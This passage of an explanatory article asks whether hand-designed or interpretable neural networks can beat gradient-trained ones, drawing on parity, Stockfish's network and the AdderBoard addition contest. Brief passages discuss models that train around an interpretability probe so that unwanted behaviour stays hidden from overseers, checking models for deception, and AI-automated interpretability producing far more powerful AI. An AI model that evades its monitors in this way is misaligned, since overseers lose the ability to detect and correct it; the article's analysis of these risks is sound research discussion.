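# Can interpretable or hand-designed neural networks outperform black-box models trained by gradient descent?

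## What is being compared

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. The input might be the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, coded as numbers, and the output might be a label for the photograph or a guess at the next word. The output depends on the network's weights, or parameters, which are the adjustable numbers it multiplies by. Networks range from toy examples with a handful of weights to the largest language models, with a trillion or more. A network's architecture is the fixed structure that determines which operations the program applies, in what order and at what size.

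Hardly anyone chooses a neural network's weights one at a time. Engineers pick an architecture, collect data and let gradient descent set the weights automatically, by repeatedly adjusting them all in the direction that reduces the error on the data. The resulting networks can work extremely well even though nobody can explain how. Some researchers think that a person or an AI system that understood what such networks compute could perhaps build smaller, faster or better ones. Others answer that understanding rarely yields efficiency and that search outperforms design when given enough computing power. The words "hand-designed", "interpretable" and "outperform" each cover several different things, so evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

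### Weights, layers and a single training step

Neural networks compute in layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The neurons' outputs are the input of the next layer.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, one neuron in the middle and one output. It has three weights, a, b and c:

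h = max(0, a·x₁ + b·x₂)

y = c·h

The function max(0, …) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the network is meant to add two positive numbers, and training starts from a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 1. For the inputs 1 and 2, the middle neuron gives 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the output is 2, but the right answer is 3. Training needs a single number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is the squared error, which here is (2 − 3)² = 1.

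The next step is to compute the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change if each weight rose slightly while the others stayed fixed. Calculus gives −2 for a, −4 for b and −4 for c. All three are negative, so raising any of the weights slightly would reduce the loss. Gradient descent subtracts a small fraction of each value, say one hundredth, from the corresponding weight, which gives a = 1.02, b = 0.54 and c = 1.04. After this one training step, the same inputs give 1.04 × (1.02 + 1.08) = 2.184, and the loss has dropped from 1 to about 0.67. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Build AI That Builds AI* compares the whole process to descending through a landscape in which height represents error.

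After many small training steps on many pairs of positive numbers, this network ends up near a = 0.88, b = 0.88 and c = 1.14. It then adds correctly, because a × c and b × c both come to 1. A person would have written a = b = c = 1 at once, which computes the same function and is easier to recognise as addition. With three weights the difference hardly matters, since anyone can do the multiplication. With billions of weights, a reader can learn almost nothing from the trained values. Such a network is a black-box model, meaning that people can measure its behaviour but cannot state its inner computation. Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, describes a trained steering network as one where every weight is in use and no one can explain why any weight has its value.

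Some tasks have no correct answers to compare a network's outputs with. A video game gives only a score, so the gradient has to come from that reward. The standard method for training game-playing networks this way is Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO).

The architecture behind today's language models is the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each position in the text its own list of numbers. Attention layers then alternate with MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron). An attention layer moves information between positions. It contains several attention heads, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes what one head adds at position i roughly as

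sum over all positions j up to i of aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W

where xⱼ is the list of numbers at position j and W is a table of weights. The factors aᵢⱼ set how much each earlier position counts; the network computes them afresh for every text, so they are not weights in the sense used here. An MLP layer processes each position separately, much as the three-weight network above processed its two inputs, only with thousands of neurons. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, neither kind of layer replaces what was there before. Each adds its output to a running list of numbers, so information from early layers stays available to late ones.

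### Three kinds of hand design

The most literal kind is hand-written weights, which a person chooses by reasoning about what each one should do, without training. Setting a = b = c = 1 in the adding network is an example. For decades, either a person set the weights directly or a program that a person wrote translated instructions into weights. In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) gave the name weight-space programming to a newer variant, in which a language model works out what the parts of another network compute, or ought to compute, and changes the weights accordingly. Oksanen compares weights to knobs, which an optimiser turns a little, millions of times, in ordinary training, whereas in weight-space programming a language model reads all the settings as text and writes new ones.

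In a hand-designed architecture, people choose the structure and training sets the weights. In a weak sense every architecture qualifies, since people choose the number and size of the layers, largely by intuition and rules of thumb according to Quanta Magazine. The interesting cases are structures that somebody chose for a stated reason. Oksanen's tractor network has 253 weights, trained with PPO, and a built-in mirror symmetry. It computes a steering signal for the actual situation and another for its mirror image, then subtracts one from the other. A tractor that has drifted left therefore gets exactly the opposite correction from one that has drifted equally far right. Because the designer built this knowledge of steering into the structure, it needs no extra weights and training cannot undo it.

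Another approach keeps a fairly standard architecture and training method but adds a constraint to push the model towards being readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train language models in which most weights must be zero. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each table of weights to zero, gradually reducing the number they keep. Each neuron ends up with only a few connections, which makes it easier to trace, though nobody decides in advance what those connections should compute.

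These three approaches differ in how much they leave to gradient descent, from nothing when the weights are written by hand to nearly everything when the designer only adds a constraint. Success with one is therefore weak evidence for the others. For example, writing a tiny adding network by hand does not show that readable language models can compete with ordinary ones, and training faster with a well-chosen architecture does not show that anyone could have written the weights.

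### Interpretable is a separate property

A network is interpretable if a person can describe what its parts compute and test whether the description is correct. These descriptions are often about a circuit, a small set of connected parts that carries out an identifiable computation. To test a proposed circuit, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues freeze each part outside it at its average value and see whether the network can still do the task. They then disable only the circuit and see whether the network fails.

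Designing a network by hand does not guarantee that it will be interpretable. People specified every operation in a standard transformer, but the trained model is still a black box. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) emphasize this gap in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* The code that defines and trains an image-recognition network fits in under 100 lines, and students learn to understand it, but access to all of the millions of trained weights does not let anyone explain how the network tells a cat from a dog. Even hand-written weights can be opaque to the people who use them. Oksanen notes that when a language model writes the weights, the engineer who requested the network may not know what each number means.

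Researchers sometimes take a network trained by gradient descent without regard for readability and work out what part of it does. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, call this post-hoc analysis and contrast it with intrinsic interpretability, where the readable parts are built into the model from the start. They count a model as intrinsically interpretable if those parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing one directly changes the output. They say such designs usually make the model somewhat less expressive or harder to train.

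How much there is to understand also depends on the task. Lillicrap and Kording contrast tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough to never lose and a perfect player can therefore be short and readable, with Go. Nobody knows a short set of rules for perfect Go, and any small set leaves out a great deal that would improve play. They expect networks with broad, human-like abilities to resemble Go, because so much of what people know is particular facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. A network can memorise such facts from its training data by storing them in its weights, while a rule like "add the digits and carry" also applies to cases that were not in the training data. A person could conceivably write a rule into weights by hand, but a long list of facts mainly needs a place to be stored. One candidate is a lookup table, a store of rows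 from which the network fetches only the few whose address matches the input.

Interpreting weights one at a time is also difficult because, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out, one weight in an ordinary network can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each. A weight may therefore have no single function.

### Better by which measure

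Judging whether one network outperforms another requires a measure of quality and something to hold equal between them. The measure is often accuracy or, for language models, perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Deciding what to hold equal is harder. It may be the number of weights, the computation used for training, the amount of data, the resources needed to run the finished model, or the human labour involved in making it.

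*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) shows that models can rank in opposite orders depending on whether efficiency is measured by the number of weights or the number of operations. The Universal Transformer, for example, reuses the same weights at every layer, so it looks very efficient per weight but needs more arithmetic to reach a given quality. The Switch Transformer holds many alternative blocks of weights and sends each token through only a small part of them, so it looks inefficient per weight but efficient per operation. Fewer operations also don't always make a model faster. A program can in principle skip every multiplication by zero, but when the zeros are scattered through a table of weights, this saves little time on the hardware the paper considers, because fetching numbers from memory takes longer than multiplying them.

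Even the number of weights depends on how one counts. AdderBoard is a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add ten-digit numbers. Under the rules Papailiopoulos maintains, a weight counts once however many times the network reuses it, and fixed numbers that mark a token's position don't count. These conventions are reasonable, but they let a designer move knowledge out of the counted weights and into the network's structure. Anyone comparing a hand-designed network with a trained one by size alone should check what the count omits.

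The computation needed to train a model can also differ from the computation needed to run it. Dehghani and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that 80 to 90 per cent of machine-learning computation goes into running models, which suggests that a search that uses a lot of computation may be well worth it if the resulting model needs little to run. They also warn against claiming that method A does almost as well as method B with a fraction of the training computation, because perhaps nobody tuned B to use less. For example, Rainbow, a standard game-playing method, looked weaker in one comparison than it did after another team re-tuned it. The same caution applies when a hand-written network beats a trained one, because the result may depend on how much effort went into the training.

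People making these comparisons most often leave out human labour. Writing weights by hand takes a great deal of thought per weight, while gradient descent takes almost none. Having a language model write the weights reduces this work but doesn't eliminate it. Oksanen lists trial runs, generated tokens, time and the engineer's effort among the resources the method uses. A network with hand-written weights needs no training data of its own, but if a language model wrote it, that model learned from an enormous amount of text. Whether to count any of that text depends on the purpose of the comparison. An engineer who already pays for the language model can leave it out, but someone asking whether understanding can replace learning from data has to include it.

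### Representable and learnable

A solution is representable in an architecture if some setting of the weights produces it, and learnable if training finds such a setting. AdderBoard therefore ranks hand-coded and trained entries separately. Hand-coded entries prove that a transformer of a given size can represent addition, whether or not gradient descent would find the weights, while trained entries show that a general-purpose training method does find weights that work.

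The standard illustration of the gap is parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A simple network can compute it in rounds. It pairs up neighbouring digits and outputs 1 for each pair that differs and 0 for each pair that matches, then does the same to the results until one digit is left. For 1011, the first round gives 1 and 0, and the second gives 1, which means odd. The number of neurons grows in proportion to the length of the string, whereas a shallow network may need twice as many neurons for each added digit.

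Nye and Saxe (2018), in *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, set the weights of such a network by hand so that it computed parity exactly for strings of 16 to 128 digits. They then added random noise to the weights and trained the network by gradient descent on 100,000 batches of 1,000 random strings each. The network recovered when the noise was small but not when it was larger, and it never found the solution from an ordinary random start. They also fixed the correct wiring in advance, so that training had to find only the values of the connections that matter. This helped somewhat, but training still failed from typical random starts.

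Parity is hard to learn by gradient descent because changing any one digit flips the answer. A network that tracks 31 of 32 digits perfectly does no better on random strings than a coin toss. Partial progress therefore doesn't improve accuracy, and the gradient doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weights.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) reports that transformers, too, are consistently difficult to train to compute parity, although researchers have built ones that do. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves why. For long enough inputs, a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly has many strings on which flipping any single digit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such strings, and the paper proves that functions without them are unlearnable once the input is long enough.

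Parity is an extreme case, unlike most tasks people want neural networks to do. Nye and Saxe found it puzzling that deep learning works so well in practice when it misses solutions this simple. Whether a network learns a task also depends on the training method, the starting weights and how the data is laid out, so a failed training run shows only that one setup failed. But when a network can represent a solution that gradient descent won't find, somebody who can write the weights directly can still build it.

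## Whether understanding a model would let engineers build a better one

Nye and Saxe could write the weights of a parity network by hand because people already knew how to compute parity. For many of the tasks that neural networks do well, such as recognising a face or continuing a paragraph, nobody can write down a method that works nearly as well as a trained network. Those who expect understanding to pay off think that the trained network itself contains such a method, which people or AI systems could read out and reuse. Their argument has four steps:

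1. A trained network that does a task well carries out some algorithm, meaning a definite procedure that leads from input to output.
2. With good enough tools, someone can extract that algorithm and state it in a form that people understand.
3. An engineer who wrote the algorithm directly, as program code or as a purpose-built network, would get something smaller, faster or easier to improve than the original.
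4. Engineers who understand trained networks can therefore build better ones.

Few people would dispute that a network is a program. People disagree about whether that program can be extracted and whether rewriting it would have any benefit.

Modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, fits the argument very well. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 gives 2. Researchers trained a small transformer on sums of this kind and worked out what it had learned. It turned each number into an angle, as if placing it on a dial, and combined the angles with formulas from trigonometry such as

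cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

to find where the sum lies on the dial. A programmer who recognises this can replace the whole network with one line of code, which adds the two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by the size of the dial. The line is exact and needs almost no computation. But people knew this method before anyone trained the network, so the example doesn't show that a network can reveal a better method than engineers already have.

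### Reading the program out of a network

Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) is an early statement of the hope that understanding a model would help engineers build a better one. It is based on conversations with Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Machine-learning researchers mostly improve their models by trying many changes and keeping those that raise a benchmark score. Olah wanted them to move to "deliberate design", finding out why a model works and using that knowledge to improve it. A compiler turns readable code into instructions for a machine, and Olah compared interpretability research to running a compiler backwards, turning a network's weights into readable code. He thought that code faithful to the network might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, so understanding a network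 would not necessarily produce a smaller program.

Olah also expected extraction to become easier for a while, because in his experience stronger image-recognition networks had clearer concepts than weaker ones. InceptionV1, for example, was easier to interpret than AlexNet. He suspected that weaker networks use muddled concepts because they lack the capacity for the right ones. He expected the trend to continue until networks reached roughly human level, after which their concepts would become alien to people. This prediction extrapolates far from a trend seen in image-recognition networks. Hubinger leaves open whether design based on interpretability can beat neural architecture search, in which a program tries many architectures and keeps the best.

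*Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss interpretability* proposes that someone who has extracted the algorithms in a language model should be able to write a language model in ordinary Python code, without a neural network. This test is much stricter than disabling a circuit to see whether one behaviour disappears, because the programmer has to supply everything the network does.

Some people who find the argument plausible consider it bad news for AI safety. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* (2023) warns that a capable AI system could work out how networks think and use that knowledge to build a far more powerful kind of AI. *Quick takes on AI is easy to control* predicts that researchers who understood their models would soon notice where the architecture wastes or duplicates work, and would switch to more capable architectures before learning how to make any of them safe. Neither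 post gives an example of this happening.

### Readable does not mean small

Converting a network into a readable form can make it far larger. In a network whose neurons all use the function max(0, …), each neuron is either on (positive) or off (zero) for a given input. For any fixed set of "on" neurons, the output is a simple weighted sum of the inputs. An engineer can therefore rewrite the network exactly as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. But 50 neurons have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of on and off, more than a thousand trillion, so a person could never read the whole tree, even though each question is readable by itself.

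A solution that can be written in readable form may still be hard to find in that form. Gradient descent can find a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, but a method that builds decision trees directly might never find the equivalent tree. This is a stronger objection to designing readable systems from scratch than to Olah's approach, in which gradient descent finds the solution first and people then translate it.

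How much smaller an extracted algorithm would be than the network also depends on what the network has learned. If many of its weights store particular facts, a program that does the same job has to store those facts too. A million lines of code full of facts and exceptions might be shorter than the network and still be too much for anyone to follow. The program is more likely to be small and understandable if most of the facts can be removed, as in the small "cognitive core" that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has proposed.

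Another obstacle is that rebuilding a model requires understanding nearly all of it, while checking whether it is deceiving its users may only require understanding the parts involved in deception. Interpretability research could therefore be good enough for safety checks and still fall far short of what a redesign requires.

### Building in the right structure

However, an engineer may not need to understand the whole algorithm, because knowing one fact about the structure of a problem can be enough to improve a network. A constraint does harm when it excludes the solutions that training would otherwise find, but one that matches the problem's structure leaves training with less to search through and can make the network both easier to read and better at its task. The mirror symmetry in Oksanen's tractor network is one example. Nielsen, in notes on the role of human knowledge in AI, quotes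 the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, which models particle physics on a grid of points. Cranmer says that some of its problems are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become solvable once researchers build in the symmetries.

Physicists knew those symmetries in advance. Nobody has a comparable list for language, so designers have to guess, and a failed guess gives them very little information about what would have been right. Crude guesses can still help. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a transformer's weights to zero, in effect guessing that each computation needs few connections. This gave them simpler circuits, but training took far more computation.

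One author of that work nevertheless doubts that even a complete understanding of a GPT model, one of OpenAI's language models, would make training much cheaper, and thinks the same effort spent on ordinary research into better training would save far more. The reason is that efficiency and understanding concern different levels of description. For example, knowing which neurons keep track of an open quotation mark doesn't help an engineer decide how many layers the next model should have. The most hopeful answer is a guess that fully interpreting a model might reveal separable parts, perhaps one that stores knowledge of the world and another that makes plans. Engineers could then build each part directly and enlarge only the one that needed it.

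### Writing AI systems in readable pieces

An engineer who wants a readable system can use any program that people can understand and that performs the task about as well as the existing network. Finding such a program cannot be harder than explaining the network, because a full explanation would itself count as one. It may be easier, because many programs would work, and some can keep a small network for the parts that are hard to explain. For example, a chess program could use a thousand short functions written by language models, each checking for something like a pair of bishops, and a small network to weigh the results.

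Segerie and Gédéon proposed such an approach in 2024, which they called constructability. Language models would write an AI system as ordinary code, one feature or correction at a time. They would submit each change as a pull request, which reviewers would check before adding it to the program. Small neural networks would handle whatever is too hard to write as code. Segerie and Gédéon hope that such systems could outperform opaque ones on some measures, such as running speed or data requirements. They cite Eureka as a precedent. It uses a language model to write reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behaviour during training. Its formulas did better than those of human experts and stayed short as they improved.

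Segerie and Gédéon also estimate how large a readable system might have to be. A person who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code per concept, that makes 100 million lines, the size they give for macOS. By this estimate, the task looks enormous but not absurd. However, they assume that knowledge comes in separate concepts and that ten lines are enough for each. These assumptions are much of what the critics doubt. Segerie and Gédéon acknowledge that their plan depends on whether systems made of separate, explainable parts can match densely connected networks.

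They tried a small version on images. The task was to decide whether a picture belonged to a particular flower category. There were equal numbers of flower and non-flower pictures, so guessing would be right half the time. They divided a flower into a head, a leaf and a stem, and the head into petals and a central disk, then trained a small network to recognise each piece and combined the results. The combined system was right 76 per cent of the time. An ordinary network with about 1,000 weights, trained on the whole task at once, was right 92 per cent of the time.

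The readable system thus made three times as many errors. It wasn't smaller either, since the leaf and stem recognisers alone had 960 weights each. But its parts were interchangeable. Segerie and Gédéon could replace the petal recogniser with another, trained from a different random start on slightly different data, without a noticeable loss of accuracy. They could also see that the disk recogniser was failing on a particular picture, so they knew which part to repair. One prototype for one flower category can't show what a larger effort would achieve. Gradient descent also trained all the parts, so the experiment tested a hand-designed architecture rather than a system written in plain code.

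Readable models do better when the inputs are already meaningful quantities. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued that they often match black-box models on tabular data, where each column records something like a person's age or number of previous arrests. For example, US courts have used a commercial scoring system called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin and her colleagues used a computer to search for the best short list of rules, and the three it found predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did on data from Florida, using only age, sex and previous offences.

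This is a success for readability, but a narrow one. New arrests are hard to predict from such data, so a more complicated model has little room to do better. The people who chose the columns had also done much of the work of finding useful features, which a network must do for itself with photographs, where a single pixel means almost nothing. And although anyone can read the three rules, a computer found them by search, so they don't show that human design can outperform search.

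### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known argument against relying on human understanding. It draws on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built in what they knew about the task, which helped at first but later stopped helping or even got in the way. The breakthrough came from general methods that used far more computation. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to improve indefinitely with more computation.

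Sutton's explanation is that computation has become exponentially cheaper for decades, but researchers tend to plan as if the amount they have will stay fixed. If it did, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period than a typical research project, however, much more computation becomes available, and systems full of special knowledge are often too complicated to take advantage of it. Sutton adds that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods a system needs to make its own discoveries.

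Most of Sutton's examples concern what people believed about a task before any network had learned it. An algorithm extracted from a trained network is different, because the network learned it during training. Sutton's objection still partly applies, because the extracted algorithm is fixed, and a network trained next year with ten times the computation may learn a better one. The engineers would then have to start the extraction again.

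Segerie and Gédéon reply that the lesson requires computation and search but not deep learning, and that language models writing and testing code would use both on a large scale. This answers the point about cheap computation but not the one about complexity, since the code would still have to contain everything the system knows. Sutton accepts that some structure belongs in a network. He notes that modern vision systems still build in convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every place in an image. Designers chose convolution because an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

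Nielsen questions the history behind Sutton's lesson. Sutton's first example of brute-force search is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, but it judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One rule, for example, gave a rook about half the usual credit for controlling a column if the pawn in its way might soon capture something. Deep Blue's creators considered this rule critical in the second game of the match. The later program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, without such features. Nielsen guesses, without claiming evidence, that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. If so, the lesson may hold in the long run without being a guide to what engineers should build now.

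### How a network replaced Stockfish's hand-written evaluation

Chess also offers a more controlled comparison, because the developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, could replace one part and leave the rest unchanged. Stockfish looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and, wherever it stops, gives the position a score for how good it is. For years it calculated this score with a formula that combined chess concepts devised by experts. The developers tuned the formula by running test games.

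Segerie and Gédéon calculate that Stockfish, using the formula, rose from 2748 to 3528 Elo between versions 1 and 10, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. Elo is a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. They cite Stockfish's progress as evidence that people can make a readable program superhuman without its code becoming unmanageably long.

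On 6 August 2020 the developers added a neural network that could replace the formula. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two test matches between versions with and without the network. In 60,000 fast games, the network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a lead of about 93 Elo. In the second match, of 40,000 games with twice the thinking time and eight processor threads instead of one, it led by about 89 Elo. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that the first official release with the network was about 130 Elo stronger than its predecessor, although that figure includes every other change to the program.

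The gap then widened to about 250 Elo, according to the project's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. At that gap, the old formula would be expected to score 19 per cent against the network. The developers deleted the formula from the code in August 2023, and Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, was the first official version without it.

The hand-written formula was smaller and faster than the network that beat it. According to *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, the early network had about 10.5 million weights and cut the program's speed from about 100 million positions a second to about 50 million. The program still played better because it judged each position more accurately. This is probably because experts can only write down patterns they have noticed and can describe, while training can use any pattern that helps predict who is winning.

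The network's structure, however, was the work of a designer who had thought carefully about how chess programs run. Yu Nasu first proposed it for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Each input says whether a certain kind of piece stands on a certain square while the king stands on another. There are 41,024 such inputs for each king, but at most 30 of them are switched on at once. For each king, the first layer produces 256 numbers by adding up one column of 256 weights for every input that is on. If a knight moves from g1 to f3, the program can update these sums without starting again:

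new sums = old sums − column for knight on g1 + column for knight on f3

An ordinary move therefore takes two column additions or subtractions, and a capture takes three. Adding up all the active columns from scratch could take 30, and an ordinary layer that didn't skip the zeros would need 41,024. The program has to rebuild a king's sums only when that king moves. The remaining layers can't use this trick, so they are kept tiny, with about 17,500 weights in total.

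Nasu's design relies on the fact that a move changes very little on the board, and doesn't require knowing what any of the 256 sums means. Stockfish is therefore good evidence that a hand-designed architecture can make a trained network more useful, but it isn't evidence that anyone can extract a better evaluation from a network by reading its weights.

Human knowledge of chess has meanwhile moved to other parts of the system. The old formula helped train the networks that replaced it, as the early ones learned from positions that the classical version of Stockfish had scored by looking many moves ahead. The developers later turned to positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, a program whose much larger network learned from games against itself. They used more than 100 billion of these positions for Stockfish 18, released in 2026. That version also gave the network new inputs that show which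 pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19, also from 2026, added inputs for pairs of pawns. These are familiar chess concepts. The developers make a threat easy for the network to detect, but training now determines how much it is worth. The two releases gained up to 46 and 44 Elo over their predecessors, but they also improved the search or the training, so the totals don't show how much the new inputs contributed.

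Segerie and Gédéon cite a project in which researchers found concepts inside AlphaZero that went beyond human chess knowledge and taught them to grandmasters. This is the closest chess example to the extraction argument, and it shows that people can learn something new from a trained network. But the researchers did not use the concepts to build a smaller or stronger chess program.

### Steering gradient descent

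Engineers might also improve a network by using their understanding of it to change what it learns during training, rather than rewriting it afterwards. The interpretability company Goodfire proposes this in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). It explicitly rejects writing networks by hand or building in human rules of thumb. Instead, it wants to use interpretability to see what each training example would teach a model, and then have the model learn only the useful part.

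Goodfire gives the example of a text that solves simple mathematics problems in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that translates a model's internal numbers into a longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. Ideally, each entry corresponds to a concept that people can name. Researchers can compare these entries with the gradient to estimate which concepts a training step would strengthen. They could then accept the change to mathematics and reject the pirate speech.

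Deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't work, because training on the texts still rewards pirate speech and gradient descent finds another way to represent it. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this problem and hopes that they will let models learn from fewer examples. It also presents the approach as compatible with the bitter lesson, because the approach adds computation to a general training method rather than replacing it with human knowledge. The company acknowledges that the pirate case is a toy example, and there are simpler ways to solve it, such as rewriting the texts in plain English. The claim that steering makes training more efficient therefore still needs to be tested against these simpler methods.

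*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* raises a more basic objection. If training rewards a model for scoring well on an interpretability tool, the model may change in ways the tool can't detect. The unwanted behaviour would then remain in parts of the model that nobody understands, and the researchers would have made the tool less useful for finding it.

Goodfire accepts that naive versions of its approach fail in this way. Its experiment on hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact) used a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal numbers whether a statement is false. The probe ran on a frozen copy of the model, so training could not improve the score by changing the numbers the probe relied on. Goodfire reports that this method reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could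 still detect hallucinations in the trained model. As a broader safeguard, Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, but describes this as hypothetical. The two sets may also share a weakness, since many current tools rely on the same assumptions about how models store concepts.

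## Adding ten-digit numbers with hand-set and with learned weights

People can write a neural network's weights for addition from the method taught in school, without first studying a trained network. Addition therefore allows a direct comparison between hand-written weights and weights found by gradient descent. AdderBoard, the contest for the smallest transformer that adds ten-digit numbers, had collected 40 such networks by April 2026, about half of them hand-coded and half trained.

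### The contest

AdderBoard grew out of a test of coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs on their own. Papailiopoulos gave two of them, Claude Code and Codex, the same instruction to train the smallest transformer they could to add ten-digit numbers with at least 99 per cent accuracy. Claude Code's transformer had 6,080 weights and Codex's had 1,644. Papailiopoulos then opened the problem to everyone.

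An entry receives two whole numbers between 0 and 9,999,999,999 and must write out their sum. It qualifies if it gets at least 99 per cent of 10,000 random test sums exactly right. The checking program also tries ten special cases, including sums with the longest possible chains of carries. There are 10²⁰ possible pairs, so a tiny network can't pass by memorising answers.

Because one line of ordinary code can add two numbers, the rules require the network to do the addition itself. The network must contain an attention layer and output one digit at a time, with each digit becoming part of the input for the next. The surrounding program may not pair up digits or keep track of carries. As a rough test, the same program should be usable for a different task just by loading different weights.

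By April 2026, the smallest trained entry on the board had 62 weights and the smallest hand-coded one had 10. There are smaller networks that are not on the board. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 weights, and *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that an AI agent designed one with 5 weights in a single eight-minute run that cost $1.05. Both networks got all 10,010 test sums right.

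### A hand-written adder, step by step

In *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, a contestant who goes by alexlitz explains a hand-coded entry with 36 weights. The network computes the whole sum as a single number and then outputs its digits from left to right, instead of adding one column at a time as taught in school.

In a shorter example, 47 + 85, the network reads a start marker, then 4, 7, +, 8, 5 and =. It has to line up the digits so that the 4 and the 8 count as tens and the 7 and the 5 as units. An attention head in the first layer does this by measuring how far each digit is from the marker before it, which is the start marker for 4 and 7 and the plus sign for 8 and 5.

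The head uses ALiBi, a standard technique that lowers an attention score in proportion to distance. Attention takes the exponential of each score to get a factor, so lowering the score by ln 10 (about 2.3) per position divides the factor by ten at each step. The first digit after a marker gets a tenth of the marker's factor, and the second gets a hundredth. Multiplying these by 100 gives the place values 10 and 1.

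Ordinary attention would spoil this, because it makes the factors at each position add up to 1. A head that looked at only one marker would give it a factor of 1 from any distance. The design therefore uses a variant with an extra 1 in the denominator:

factor at distance k = e⁻³⁰ · 10⁻ᵏ / (1 + sum of all such terms)

The e⁻³⁰ makes the sum so small that the denominator is practically 1, so the result is almost exactly a power of ten. The start marker still slightly affects digits after the plus sign. In the full ten-digit version, alexlitz pads every number with zeros, so the markers are always 11 positions apart and the same small correction works everywhere.

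The MLP part of the first layer then multiplies each digit by its place value:

| Token | start | 4 | 7 | + | 8 | 5 | = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place value | – | 10 | 1 | – | 10 | 1 | – |
| Contribution | 0 | 40 | 7 | 0 | 80 | 5 | 0 |

The second layer attends equally to every position, so it averages these contributions. The average is the total, 132, divided by a number that depends only on the length of the text. The network divides everything it compares with the total by the same number, so the division does not change the answer.

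The 7 and the 5 add 12 to the total, and the carry appears when the network writes the total in digits, so no part of the network carries a one. At each place, the network compares what is left of the total with ten candidates. Each candidate is a digit from 0 to 9 plus a half, multiplied by the place value. In the hundreds place, the candidates are 50, 150, 250 and so on. The nearest to 132 is 150, so the network writes 1. Place values after the equals sign are negative, so writing the 1 takes 100 off the total.

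| Place | Left of the total | Nearest candidate | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 132 | 150 | 1 |
| Tens | 32 | 35 | 3 |
| Units | 2 | 1.5 and 2.5 | 2 |

In the last row, 2 is equally far from 1.5 and 2.5, so the design has to round up there. The network measures distances with ordinary neurons, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x) for each error x. The sum of the two is the size of the error, and the network chooses the digit with the smallest error.

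This method needs 64-bit numbers because a single value has to hold the whole sum, which can have 11 digits. The 32-bit numbers common in machine learning are accurate to about 7 digits. Near ten billion, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1,024 apart, so the network would lose the last three digits. Neighbouring 64-bit numbers there are only about two millionths apart.

### How the trained networks got small

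The trained entries shrank largely because contestants kept changing the structure of the networks whose weights were set by training. Zarechnev started from another contestant's network with 242 weights and reached 57 in twelve steps, with help from Claude. Many of the steps used either low-rank tables or tying. A low-rank table replaces a full table of weights with the product of smaller ones. A full 5 × 5 table has 25 weights, but one made by multiplying a column of 5 by a row of 5 has only 10. Tying means using the same weights in several places, and these count only once in the contest.

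For example, the network represents each digit by a pair of numbers, which would normally take 20 weights for the ten digits. Zarechnev placed the digits along a circle instead:

digit d = (A · cos(s + d·t), A · sin(s + d·t))

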